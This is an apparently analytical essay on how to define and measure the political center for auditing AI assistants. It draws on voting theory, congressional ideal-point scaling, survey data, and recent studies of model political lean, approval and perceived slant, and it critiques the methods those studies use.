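The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. Like the ordinary median, it is resistant to extreme positions, but it requires deciding how much a step on immigration counts relative to a step on taxes. If immigration counts double, the geometric median moves from (1.63, 1.63) to (2.46, 1.21). The geometric median can also lose a majority vote, since B and C both prefer (2, 2) to (1.63, 1.63).

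The yolk is based more directly on majority rule. A median line has at least half of the voters on each side, counting those on the line, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. For the three voters, it is the circle inscribed in their triangle, with a radius of 1.20. Its center can also lose a vote, but its radius measures how far the voters are from having a true center. With an odd number of voters, the radius is zero if a core exists.

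Hu and Bailey report Craig Tovey's result that the yolk's radius shrinks toward zero as the number of voters grows. That would nearly solve the problem for a national electorate, but the result requires opinion to be balanced around some point. If A, B and C each stood for a third of the electorate, the radius would remain 1.20 however many people voted. In an evenly divided legislature, any line between the parties is a median line, so the yolk must be at least as wide as the gap between them.

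Researchers who report a yolk should also say how they computed it. A common shortcut in two dimensions uses only the median lines that pass through at least two voters. This approximation is good for large electorates but risky for small committees. Hu and Bailey give an example with six voters at (2, 0.1), (2, −0.1), (−2, 0.1), (−2, −0.1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the yolk has a radius of 1 but the shortcut gives about 0.1.

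The uncovered set describes the center as a set of policies rather than a single point. One policy covers another if it beats that policy and everything that policy beats, and the uncovered set contains the policies that nothing covers. For example, (2, 2) covers (5, −2.5) because all three voters prefer (2, 2), so any majority that prefers (5, −2.5) to a third policy also prefers (2, 2) to that policy. The uncovered set therefore excludes (5, −2.5), the absurd policy at the end of the agenda above. McKelvey showed that the set lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's center. This limit is tight if the yolk is small, but here it is a circle of radius 4.80 that contains all three voters.

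If the number of voters is odd and the core (the set of unbeatable policies) is a single point, the uncovered set contains only that point. The uncovered set may be larger than the core when the number of voters is even, according to *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters* (2022). In the 100-member Senate, it can therefore include other policies even when an unbeatable one exists.

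A region is often a more accurate reference for an assistant than a single point. If the yolk is small, the substitutes based on majority rule nearly coincide, and a developer can use its center. If the yolk is large, the population has no clear center in those dimensions, and two assistants at different points inside it have about equal claims to being at the center.

### Which way is up in Congress?

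Aldahoul and colleagues fitted two dimensions to Congress. They base their finding that models are more liberal than most Democratic members on the second, which political scientists usually link to civil rights and social justice. But they describe its direction inconsistently. They say the positive end represents conservative attitudes and Democrats dominate the far negative end. They then place most models "well above the Republican distribution", which would make the models more conservative than Republicans. In the same sentence, they put those models on the liberal side of the Democratic median. Elsewhere they say the models bracket the Democratic distribution, which suggests that there are models on both sides of it.

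These descriptions can't all be right, whichever way the axis points. The claim that models are liberal on this dimension is unsettled until someone checks which members and bills are at each end.

The civil rights label for the second dimension may also be wrong. It comes largely from the mid-twentieth century, when northern and southern Democrats split over segregation, and these votes date from 2007 onward. The fit also included 42 models. They can vote on bills from all ten Congresses and both chambers, but members vote only while in office and in one chamber at a time, so the models influence the result disproportionately. If the models share a tendency that members lack, such as judging bills without regard to party, the second dimension could partly separate models from members. Fitting both dimensions to members alone and then projecting the models onto them would test this.

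### Where models stand issue by issue

Named issues avoid the difficulty of interpreting an abstract second dimension. Aldahoul and colleagues scored models on each issue in the Cooperative Election Study, with the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. Across the 2022 and 2024 surveys, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican. The lean varies greatly by issue, as the scores of 39 models on the 2022 questions show:

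| Issue | Models left of the average strong Democrat | Models right of the average strong Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 36 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 35 | 0 |
| Climate | 32 | 0 |
| Executive orders | 26 | 0 |
| Abortion | 17 | 3 |
| Police | 16 | 3 |
| Gun control | 4 | 5 |
| Immigration | 2 | 1 |

On immigration, 20 of the 39 models match the average strong Democrat exactly, so the last row makes them look more moderate than they are. On gun control, most models do fall between the two groups.

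A model can be left of the average strong Democrat and still answer the way most strong Democrats do. Suppose 70% of strong Democrats give the liberal answer to every question on an issue and the other 30% give one conservative answer. A model that always gives the liberal answer is then left of the average, but so are 70% of strong Democrats. The figures show that many models answer like committed Democrats on spending and healthcare, not that they hold views outside the party's mainstream.

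The models also lean left or right on different issues. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 1.05 on gun control and −0.24 on government spending, while Falcon 3 scored 0.07 on gun control and 1.23 on abortion. Ten of the 39 models were to the right of the average strong Republican on at least one issue and to the left of the average strong Democrat on another.

Models can also have similar average leans in conversation despite differences like these. Aldahoul and colleagues took the first political question from each of 1,019 real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and put it to five other models. Three language models then judged whether each reply was conservative, liberal or neutral. In the 883 conversations with complete judgments, the original GPT replies were 6.5% conservative and 12.8% liberal, while Grok 4.1 Fast's were 13.4% conservative and 20.4% liberal. The liberal share exceeded the conservative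 share by similar amounts, 6.3 points for GPT and 7.1 for Grok, but Grok took a side much more often. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice. The judges agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.38), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Moderate voters or strong partisans

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models look moderate because their strong positions on different issues offset one another, "much like moderate voters". That description of moderate voters is disputed. The comparison between models and voters also doesn't fit the researchers' own figures for variance, which is higher the more evenly someone mixes liberal and conservative answers.

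| Group | Variance |
|---|---|
| Average model | 0.60 |
| Strong partisans | 0.61 |
| Weak partisans | 0.75 |
| Median voter | 0.79 |

The average model's variance is almost identical to that of strong partisans and well below the median voter's. The researchers say this when they discuss the variances, although they write in their introduction that most models cluster around the median voter. The figures support the partisan comparison. Offsetting positions exist, as in the ten models above, but they are not typical on these survey questions.

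A second measure that seems to support the comparison with voters mostly reflects how close someone is to the middle. Aldahoul and colleagues fitted an item response model and measured inconsistency as the inverse of each position's standard error. Strong partisans scored about 4.5 and the median voter about 5.6, and models covered roughly the same range as voters. But under the standard formula, the standard error depends on where a person is relative to the items' cutpoints, and hardly at all on whether their answers are consistent with one another. Someone near the middle, where most of the cutpoints are, gets a small standard error and therefore a high "inconsistency" score even with perfectly orderly answers.

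The consistency seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the two versions of three models:

| Model | Variance before | Variance after | Conservative answers before | Conservative answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.57 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.63 | 46% | 20% |

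Random answers would also produce a variance near 1, but the base models usually gave the same answer when the researchers reversed the options, so their answers weren't purely random. In all three models, the training moved the variance from near or above the median voter's level to about that of strong partisans, though three models are too few to establish a general rule.

### One center or a center for each issue

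An assistant can match the overall center while missing the center of every issue. If s is its score on an issue and m is the median respondent's, two different averages over K issues describe the distance:

$$\left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k-m_k)\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|s_k-m_k|$$

The left-hand formula lets a liberal departure on one issue cancel a conservative one on another, and the right-hand formula doesn't. Three models from the 2022 survey show the difference. Each entry is the model's score minus the median respondent's, so negative numbers are to the left:

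| Issue | Phi 3.5 MoE | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | −0.60 | +0.10 | −0.60 |
| Gun control | +0.80 | +0.10 | −0.35 |
| Immigration | −0.44 | +0.48 | −0.44 |
| Abortion | +0.39 | −0.25 | −0.60 |
| Climate | −0.79 | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| Police | +1.02 | −0.24 | −0.95 |
| Government spending | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.49 |
| Executive orders | −0.32 | −0.06 | −0.32 |
| **Distance with canceling** | **0.02** | **0.01** | **0.52** |
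| **Distance without canceling** | **0.57** | **0.16** | **0.52** |

Phi 3.5 MoE and Claude 4.5 Haiku both look centrist when left and right departures from the median respondent can cancel across the eight issues. But on a typical issue, Phi is even further from the median respondent than GPT-4o, which is to the left on all eight. Users who asked Phi about policing and users who asked it about climate would get answers from opposite ends of American politics. Both models' position at the overall center also depends on giving the eight issues equal weight. The main voter scale doesn't weight them equally, and both models are on its Democratic side.

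A center for each issue is the median position on that issue. The issues fix the axes, so nobody can move the center by rotating them. Majority rule also gives it some support, since in the three-voter example no change to taxes alone or immigration alone can beat (1, 1). However, it misses trades between issues. B and C would both rather change the two policies together and move to (2, 2). This matters for questions about a whole budget or party program, but not for the more common questions about a single policy.

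Estimating a separate center for each issue is also less precise. With a discrimination of 2 and cutpoints at the assistant's position, 46 items give a standard error of 0.15, but six items give 0.41. The survey's immigration score uses only four questions, and most models score 0, 0.50 or 0.94 on it. Claude 4.5 Haiku's departure of 0.48 may therefore be due to a single answer.

Gerrish and Blei offer a compromise between one position and many. Their model gives each legislator an overall position x and an adjustment z for each issue, and uses the text of a bill to estimate the share θ of it that concerns each issue. The legislator's position on that bill is

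$$x+\sum_k z_k\theta_k$$

A legislator at 1 with an adjustment of −1.5 on health would vote on a bill that is 80% about health as if at −0.2, assuming no adjustment on the rest. The model keeps each adjustment close to zero unless there is good evidence in the votes for moving it. On a bill honoring AmeriCorps, a national service program, the adjustments reduced misclassified votes from 31 to one. Across 12 years of congressional votes, the model also predicted unseen votes better than a single dimension did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Marble and Tyler, because the model uses the bill texts to identify which items belong together, while an ordinary second dimension has to be inferred from the votes alone.

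Applying the same approach to an assistant would give an overall position and the issues on which the assistant clearly departs from it. With only four questions on an issue, the approach could miss a real departure, so adding questions is a better remedy than using a more complex model.

Researchers also have to decide how broadly to define each issue. Mistral Large scored 0.06 on gun control and 0.84 on police. If a researcher merged the two into one "crime" issue with equal weights, the model's score would be 0.45 and the average of the two medians would be 0.38, so the model would look close to the center again. Publishing the list of issues before testing any model prevents a developer from choosing the grouping that makes its assistant look most centrist.

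## When the center moves

A center describes a population at one time, whether it is a single point or a separate median for each issue. Suppose an audit puts an assistant 0.30 to the left of the median voter, and a repeat two years later puts it 0.40 to the left. Voters may have moved right, or the developer may have released a version that answers further to the left. The items may also have changed meaning while their wording stayed the same. A proposal to raise the minimum wage to $15, for example, becomes more moderate as prices rise, so supporting it becomes weaker evidence of a left-wing position. Telling these explanations apart requires a scale on which positions from different years can be compared.

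### Tying the years together

Political scientists connect legislative scales over time through members who serve in several Congresses. Suppose three members score −0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale fitted to one Congress, and −0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on the scale for the next. If their views stayed the same, the second scale's zero is 0.2 further left, and the analyst should subtract 0.2 from everyone's second score, including the newcomers'. If all three moved right by 0.2, the analyst should leave the scores alone. Both accounts fit the votes equally well, because the predicted vote depends only on the distance between a member and a bill's cutpoint.

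DW-NOMINATE, the version of NOMINATE designed for comparing Congresses, deals with this by restricting how members' positions can change. Saunders explains that it allows only smooth movement, so the method itself produces part of the stability that people see in members' careers. A variant by Timothy Nokken and Keith Poole lets a member's position change freely from one Congress to the next, and its scores can differ noticeably from the standard ones. *How Congress Became a Partisan Battlefield* (2026), an example paper for a data analysis course, reports that the Alabama Democrat George Andrews scored −0.030 in 1947–1948 on the standard version and −0.187 on the variant. But the variant takes the bills' positions from the standard fit, so it can't reveal a movement that all members shared either.

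For the Supreme Court, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn introduced a model in 2002 in which a justice's position each term is last term's position plus a random step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1}+e_t,\qquad e_t\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

If τ is 0.1, a justice's typical movement under the model's prior is 0.1 in one term and about 0.32 over ten, though the votes can override this. A small τ spreads a sudden change over several terms, and a large τ can make a few unusual cases look like a change of view. The model also treats each justice's steps as independent, so it tends to attribute a movement by the whole Court to a change in the cases.

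Michael Bailey, another political scientist, added more direct evidence by counting later statements about old cases as votes on those cases. In 1992, for example, Clarence Thomas joined an opinion that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, was wrong. If this counts as a vote on *Roe*, Thomas can be compared with the justices who decided it. The method assumes that a statement is equivalent to a vote and that *Roe* posed the same question in both years. The second assumption is debatable because by 1992 *Roe* had been precedent for nearly two decades.

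Survey researchers repeat questions word for word and assume that people still understand them the same way. If the answers to one question shift much more than the answers to the others, researchers can stop using it as a bridging item. If the answers to all of them shift together, researchers can't tell from the answers whether people's views changed or their understanding of the questions did.

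### Two survey years, two scales

Aldahoul and colleagues report that the average strong Democrat scored −3.06 in 2022 and −2.53 in 2024. They fitted each year's scale separately, to that year's respondents, so each scale has its own zero and unit. The difference of 0.53 is therefore not evidence that strong Democrats became more moderate or more extreme.

The results for the models in the same comparison confirm this. The assistant versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B also appear to have moved right, from around −2.75 on the 2022 scale to between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 scale. But the same versions answered both sets of questions, so their apparent movement must come from the questions and the scales.

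On a scale that places the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1, every position would stay the same if all Americans moved right by the same amount. To detect such a shift, researchers could instead fit one scale to both years, using the questions that the two surveys share as bridging items.

### Congress since the 1970s

The best long series for Congress gives party averages rather than medians. The figures for 1971–1972 and 2021–2022 come from Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today’s Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014), which Pew later updated. Those for the Congress that began in 2025 come from *How Congress Became a Partisan Battlefield*.

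| House of Representatives | Average Democrat | Average Republican | Gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1972 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| 2021–2022 | −0.38 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 2025–2026 | −0.39 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

The gap between the parties grew by 0.35, but the midpoint moved only 0.10 to the right. An assistant that stayed at 0 would have been slightly to the right of the midpoint in 1971 and slightly to the left of it now.

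The space between the parties changed much more. In the 1960s, 90% of House Democrats were to the left of −0.04 and 90% of Republicans were to the right of 0.07. In the 2020s, those cutoffs are −0.24 and 0.31. An assistant at 0.25 would have been among the Republicans in the 1960s but is between the parties today. If a developer defines the center as the whole interval between the parties, polarization makes the test easier to pass. Similarly, a score of 0.3 was about average for a Senate Republican until the late 1970s, but now belongs to roughly the third-least conservative Republican senator (CNS Maryland, 2025).

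Most of this change came from new members replacing old ones rather than from members changing their minds. Saunders cites an estimate by Sean Theriault that sitting members account for about a third of modern polarization. Among House Democrats, the entire leftward movement happened in the South. According to Pew Research Center, the average for Southern Democrats went from −0.144 to −0.383, while the average for other Democrats went from −0.388 to −0.381.

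The comparison over time is valid only if the scale stayed in place. *How Congress Became a Partisan Battlefield* notes that nobody can fully verify this, and that part of the Republicans' larger shift may reflect a change in which bills reach the floor. A team that switched methods between audits could also report movement that never happened. Seo and colleagues found that correcting for protest votes noticeably changed the Republican median in the 115th and 118th Congresses. Comparisons over longer periods are riskier. Lewis (2026), in *Polarization in Congress*, gives the House gap for 1879 as 0.79, but scholars disagree about how precisely that can be compared with today's 0.91.

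Counting votes doesn't require a scale. In 2025, most Democrats opposed most Republicans on 85.3% of roll calls, ten percentage points above the previous record, according to Saunders. Roll Call (2026) reports that Senate Republicans won 577 of the 616 such votes in their chamber. These counts show that the parties oppose each other more often, but not how far apart they are. If leaders scheduled only bills with cutpoints in the empty space between the parties, every vote would split the parties even though no member had moved.

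### Same-sex marriage

Few American opinions have moved as far as support for same-sex marriage. It rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in May 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Gallup reported with its 2024 results that support first passed 50% in 2011. In *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*, Lotz (2026) reports that from 2004 to 2026 support rose from 54% to 87% among Democrats, from 48% to 67% among independents and from 22% to 37% among Republicans. More than half of Republicans had supported it about four years earlier. Fortune (2026) describes the views of Democrats and independents as largely stable in the latest survey.

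On a yes-or-no question, the median respondent gives the majority's answer. An assistant that always supported same-sex marriage would therefore have disagreed with the median American in 1996 and agreed since the early 2010s. The recent six-point fall in support hasn't changed the median answer.

The series also shows how hard it is to tell a change in people from a change in an item. Suppose that voters' positions follow a bell curve and that everyone to the left of the cutpoint supports same-sex marriage. The cutpoint was then 0.61 standard deviations to the left of the median voter in 1996 and 0.55 to the right in 2022. Either the median voter moved left by about 1.17 standard deviations on politics in general, or the cutpoint for this question moved right.

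Other survey questions can help show whether voters moved left in general or mainly on same-sex marriage. If a general move explained the whole change in support for same-sex marriage, a liberal proposal with 50% support in 1996 would have had about 88% by 2022. Opinion on abortion and gun control hasn't moved nearly that much, so most of the change was probably specific to same-sex marriage. An analyst who used the marriage question to put 1996 and 2022 on the same scale would mistake that change for a general move to the left.

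Words can change meaning as well. *Frankly Speaking* (2026) compared the contexts in which members of Congress used 16 political terms over 16 years. On a measure where 0 means the contexts stayed the same, the average shift was 0.53 for Democrats and 0.52 for Republicans. By 2022, Republicans mostly used "trust" near words such as "weaponized" and "delegitimize", while Democrats also used it for ethical concerns such as blind trusts. The two parties' voters might therefore think of different things when asked about trust in elections, although politicians' language is only indirect evidence of how voters understand a question.

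### The assistant changes too

Developers can change an assistant much faster than an electorate changes its mind. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares two releases of Grok using the same conversations. Grok 3 took a position in 8% or fewer of its answers to the first test question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. An ideal point for Grok 3 would rest on so few such answers that the two releases would be hard to compare, and nobody can collect more because Grok 3 is no longer available.

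Successive versions of a model don't necessarily keep moving in one direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistent models are in tone and helpfulness across politically contrasting requests. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.1 52.1%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. These scores measure consistency rather than political position, but they are a good reason to audit every release instead of extrapolating from the last one.

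A model can also change while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. But some differences between audits are noise. In another study the paper reviews, the same version of a model gave different answers when a question was repeated 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, depending on the model. Auditors who find that 5% of answers changed need to know which of these error rates applies.

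Smaller changes happen within weeks. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) followed several chatbots before the November 2026 midterm elections. Waiting a month generally changed a judgment less than switching to another chatbot. The main exception was Mistral, whose average drift reached 1.0 points after a change of system. For the other models, a quarter of the judgments of presidential actions drifted by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points within 25 days. The paper lists model updates, changes in how a chatbot routes requests, and web search as possible causes. With web search, an assistant can follow public opinion even if its developer changes nothing.

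These changes can be abrupt. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracked 12 models for more than 100 days and found both sudden steps and irregular variation, though it measured the similarity of texts rather than political positions.

Auditors can include a saved copy of an open-weight model in every audit as an inexpensive precaution. The copy's weights can't change, so if its score moves, the cause is the audit's items, prompts, grading or scale.

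### The same assistant, closer and further away

Even with perfect measurements, an assistant can move toward one center and away from another. In this example, all positions are on one common scale:

| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Assistant | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Assistant's distance from the old median | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Assistant's distance from the current median | 0.30 | 0.40 |

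The assistant moved right by 0.10 while voters moved right by 0.20. It is now a third closer to the old center but a third further from the new one, so a developer and a critic could truthfully make opposite claims about whether it moved toward the center.

A fixed center is better for judging what the developer did, because voters' movements can't affect the result, while a moving center is better for judging whether the assistant is neutral for its current users. If neutrality means standing where the public stands, those users have little reason to care about the median of an earlier year.

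The two distances also differ in how much they depend on aligning the scale across years. If an alignment error shifts all positions in the second audit left by 0.10, the assistant appears at −0.30 and the median at 0.10. The distance between them is still 0.40, but the distance from the old median is now 0.30, so the assistant no longer appears to have moved closer to it. The distance from the current median is therefore the safer measure when the alignment between years is weak.

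### When to update the center

A developer who uses a moving center needs a rule for updating it. The center can stay frozen at one date, follow a rolling average, or change at scheduled refits. Here are the three rules applied to an electorate that moves right and then mostly returns. The rolling average covers three years, the refits happen in years 1 and 5, and the median was also 0.00 before year 1.

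| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual median | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Frozen in year 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rolling average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Scheduled refit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rolling average dampens the shift but peaks in year 5, after opinion has returned. The scheduled refit misses the shift only because no refit happened to fall during it. With refits in years 3 and 7, the center would have stayed at 0.20 through year 6. Outsiders can easily check a refit schedule if the developer publishes it before knowing the results.

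Legislatures need different treatment because a change of majority can move the chamber median across the gap between the parties. If the median alternates between −0.10 and 0.21, refitting after every election would make the assistant alternate too. A long rolling average would stay near 0.05.

The main objection to a moving center is that it follows any change in opinion, including growing hostility to a minority's rights. Freezing the center doesn't reliably protect those rights. Freezing it in 1996 would have locked in opposition to same-sex marriage, because 68% of Americans opposed it then. Freezing it in 2022 would lock in support, but a developer who picked that year for that reason would be choosing the policy rather than measuring a center. Rolling averages and scheduled refits only delay the change. Excluding basic rights from the items protects them more directly, and it works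 the same way under any update rule.

A moving center could also follow changes that assistants caused. Suppose an assistant stays at −0.30 while the median voter starts at 0 and moves 5% of the remaining distance toward it every year. After ten years the median is at −0.12 and the distance has fallen from 0.30 to 0.18. The assistant looks 40% less biased, but only because it has changed the public's views, not its own. The 5% is invented and probably far too high for ordinary use, since Aldahoul and colleagues detected persuasion only when they told models to argue for one side.

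A frozen center would show this, because the assistant would still be 0.30 away from it. But it wouldn't show why voters had moved left, and their reasons might have nothing to do with assistants. Comparing heavy users of assistants with similar people who rarely use them would give some evidence, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

When the center is that of an electorate, it is probably best to refit the target on a schedule, with the dates, items and population fixed in advance, and to keep a frozen center only as a record. If the refitted center moves closer to an assistant whose position hasn't changed, the developer should investigate before reporting an improvement.

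## Checking neutrality by approval and balance instead of position

A developer could judge an assistant's answers instead of its position, which would avoid having to choose a center and decide when to update it. Some researchers ask people on opposing sides whether they approve of an answer. Others ask people or language models whether an answer favors one side, or check whether an assistant helps both sides equally well. These tests measure neutrality more as even treatment than as a middle position, and they can reveal problems that an ideal point does not show.

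### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that an assistant should answer a controversial question so that people on each side would approve of the answer equally and as much as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. The idea builds on a Wikipedia policy under which the parties to a dispute need to agree only that an article presents their views fairly. Stray rejects a simpler standard, that an assistant should never change anyone's political views, because such an assistant would have to hide good arguments from people they might persuade.

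Stray and colleagues, who argue that neither the zero of a political test nor the distribution of public opinion is neutral in itself, have since turned the idea into a formula and a large experiment. For a given prompt, let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval that an answer y gets from the two sides. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P, if no other possible answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The maximum equal approval answer is

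$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in P}\,|s_1(y)-s_2(y)|$$

If answers didn't have to be on the frontier, a refusal that both sides scored at 0.2 would count as perfectly neutral. If the frontier has no gaps and includes answers that favor each side, it contains exactly one point where approval is equal. Researchers can't test every possible answer, so in practice they pick the best of those they have tried.

The experiment covered 20 American policy issues, with ten prompts each. Nearly all the prompts came from Reddit posts, and they ranged from neutral questions to strongly charged ones. Five models gave their default answer to every prompt. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs. This produced 1,600 answers in total. Each of 7,434 Americans took a side on four issues and rated one answer per issue,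 without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers converted agreement with "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on the frontier | Share of issues where it was the maximum equal approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
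| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |

Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. For the balanced answers, the average gap between the two groups was only 0.01. When GPT argued for a participant's own side, approval averaged 0.74 among conservatives and 0.75 among liberals. Switching to a balanced answer lowered approval on each side by only about 0.06, or 8%. When the researchers asked participants whether the answer was fair instead of whether they approved of it, the drop was at most 2%.

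Approval of balanced answers was fairly mild, typically a little below "agree" (0.75 on a scale with a midpoint of 0.5). Averages over 20 issues also hide some hard cases. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer was balanced rather than on their side, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. The researchers think these participants objected to hearing the other side at all, in which case better arguments won't close the gap.

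### A middle position can still please one side more

Position and approval can diverge widely, as they do for GPT 5.4. On the congressional scale of Aldahoul and colleagues, it is among the most conservative models, and on gun control its survey answers match those of the median American respondent. Yet its default answers had the largest liberal lean in the approval experiment. Asking it for a balanced answer cut the approval gap from 0.12 to 0.01. The two studies used different questions, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who knew only the model's ideal point would have guessed wrong about which users liked its answers. An ideal point also could not have been used to measure the improvement, because the balanced answers don't take a side.

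The two sides approved of Grok's default answers almost equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The average gap in approval is also small partly because gaps in opposite directions cancel, as opposing positions do when averaged. Liberals approved of Grok's answers on abortion and affirmative action more than conservatives did, while conservatives approved more of its answers on deportation and transgender athletes. A developer should therefore report the size of the gap on each issue, ignoring its direction, before averaging.

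A position score can catch political bias that approval ratings miss. An assistant could write a balanced essay on every policy and still choose the left-wing option whenever a user asks it to pick one. People who rated only the essays wouldn't see this pattern, but it would show up in the assistant's answers to a yes-or-no questionnaire.

Approval also doesn't test whether an answer is true, since both sides can approve of a false claim they both believe. Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value, because they think a definition of neutrality has to deal with disagreements that facts can't settle. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers toward accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

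### How slanted Americans think the models are

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans directly whether answers were slanted. The participants compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and made 180,126 judgments. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarizes the study.

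*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. People's average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

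The Democrats' ratings are the most informative part of this result. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, a tendency psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect could explain why Republicans see a left-wing slant in a neutral answer, but it would make Democrats see a right-wing slant.

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance, and people then perceived less slant in the answers, rated them higher in quality and were more willing to use the model. The effect on perceived slant was largest among Republicans. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "complex" and "balance", so some of the improvement may have come from tone. Such words can make an answer seem more balanced than it is, for example when it calls an issue complex but gives four arguments for one side and one for the other.

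Whether an answer's average perceived slant is zero also depends on who rates it. If Democrats place an answer 0.2 to the right of neutral and Republicans place it 0.2 to the left, the average is zero with equal numbers of each, but 0.04 to the right if 60% of the raters are Democrats. As Stray and colleagues point out, an answer can also have no slant and still be poor, as when an assistant refuses.

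Results for Grok vary more than for any other model family in these studies. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans rated Grok the most left-slanted of the major models when the study was repeated on models released by late summer 2025. The later Grok 4.1 received nearly equal approval from both sides in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, and Aldahoul and colleagues found Grok models the most conservative on average in one of their analyses. Some of this variation may reflect real changes between versions. But the studies also measured different quantities, and there is no reason to expect perceived slant, approval and position to rank models in the same order.

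### Thirty-word answers and real conversations

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested whether chatbots gave arguments from the left, the right or both. Business Today (2026) reports that about 80% of OpenAI's answers contained only left-leaning arguments and about 17% contained arguments from both sides. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Gemini offered both perspectives.

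The instructions probably produced much of the 80%. They limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, and asked for ninth-grade language. A critic who reran the test on GPT-5.5 got much the same result with the original instructions, but the share of left-only answers changed a great deal with the setup:

| Setup | GPT-5.5 answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
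| Original instructions | about 80% |
| No word limit | 62% |
| No instructions about format | 34% |
| No instructions, and no questions about fringe positions | 15.8% |

With Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 38% under the original instructions to zero in the last setup. The criticism of the short format seems right, because few users ask for political answers in 30 words.

The last setup kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, which few Republicans support. The rule is sensible, but it relies on the opinions of two parties' supporters at one point in time, so the choice of questions makes the test depend on an anchor population.

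Including both sides' arguments also isn't enough to make an answer neutral, because the answer can still make clear which side it favors. When models regraded GPT-5.5's answers from the last setup more strictly, they found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of the answers, although only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration.

Aldahoul and colleagues replayed 883 real conversations and used language models to judge the replies, which is closer to ordinary use than any of these tests. Liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones for every model. The difference was 6 to 7 percentage points for the original GPT replies and Grok 4.1 Fast, but among the other four models it ranged from 12.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3.

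The judges' labels are only moderately reliable, with an average kappa of 0.38. If judges call 74% of replies neutral, 20% liberal and 6% conservative, two judges would agree on about 59% of replies by chance. A kappa of 0.38 then means they agreed on about 75%. Majority voting among the three judges removes some random errors, but not errors they share.

The paper also wrongly says that the judges came from companies that hadn't supplied any of the models under test. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral judged replies from other Anthropic and Mistral models, and GPT-4o judged the original GPT replies.

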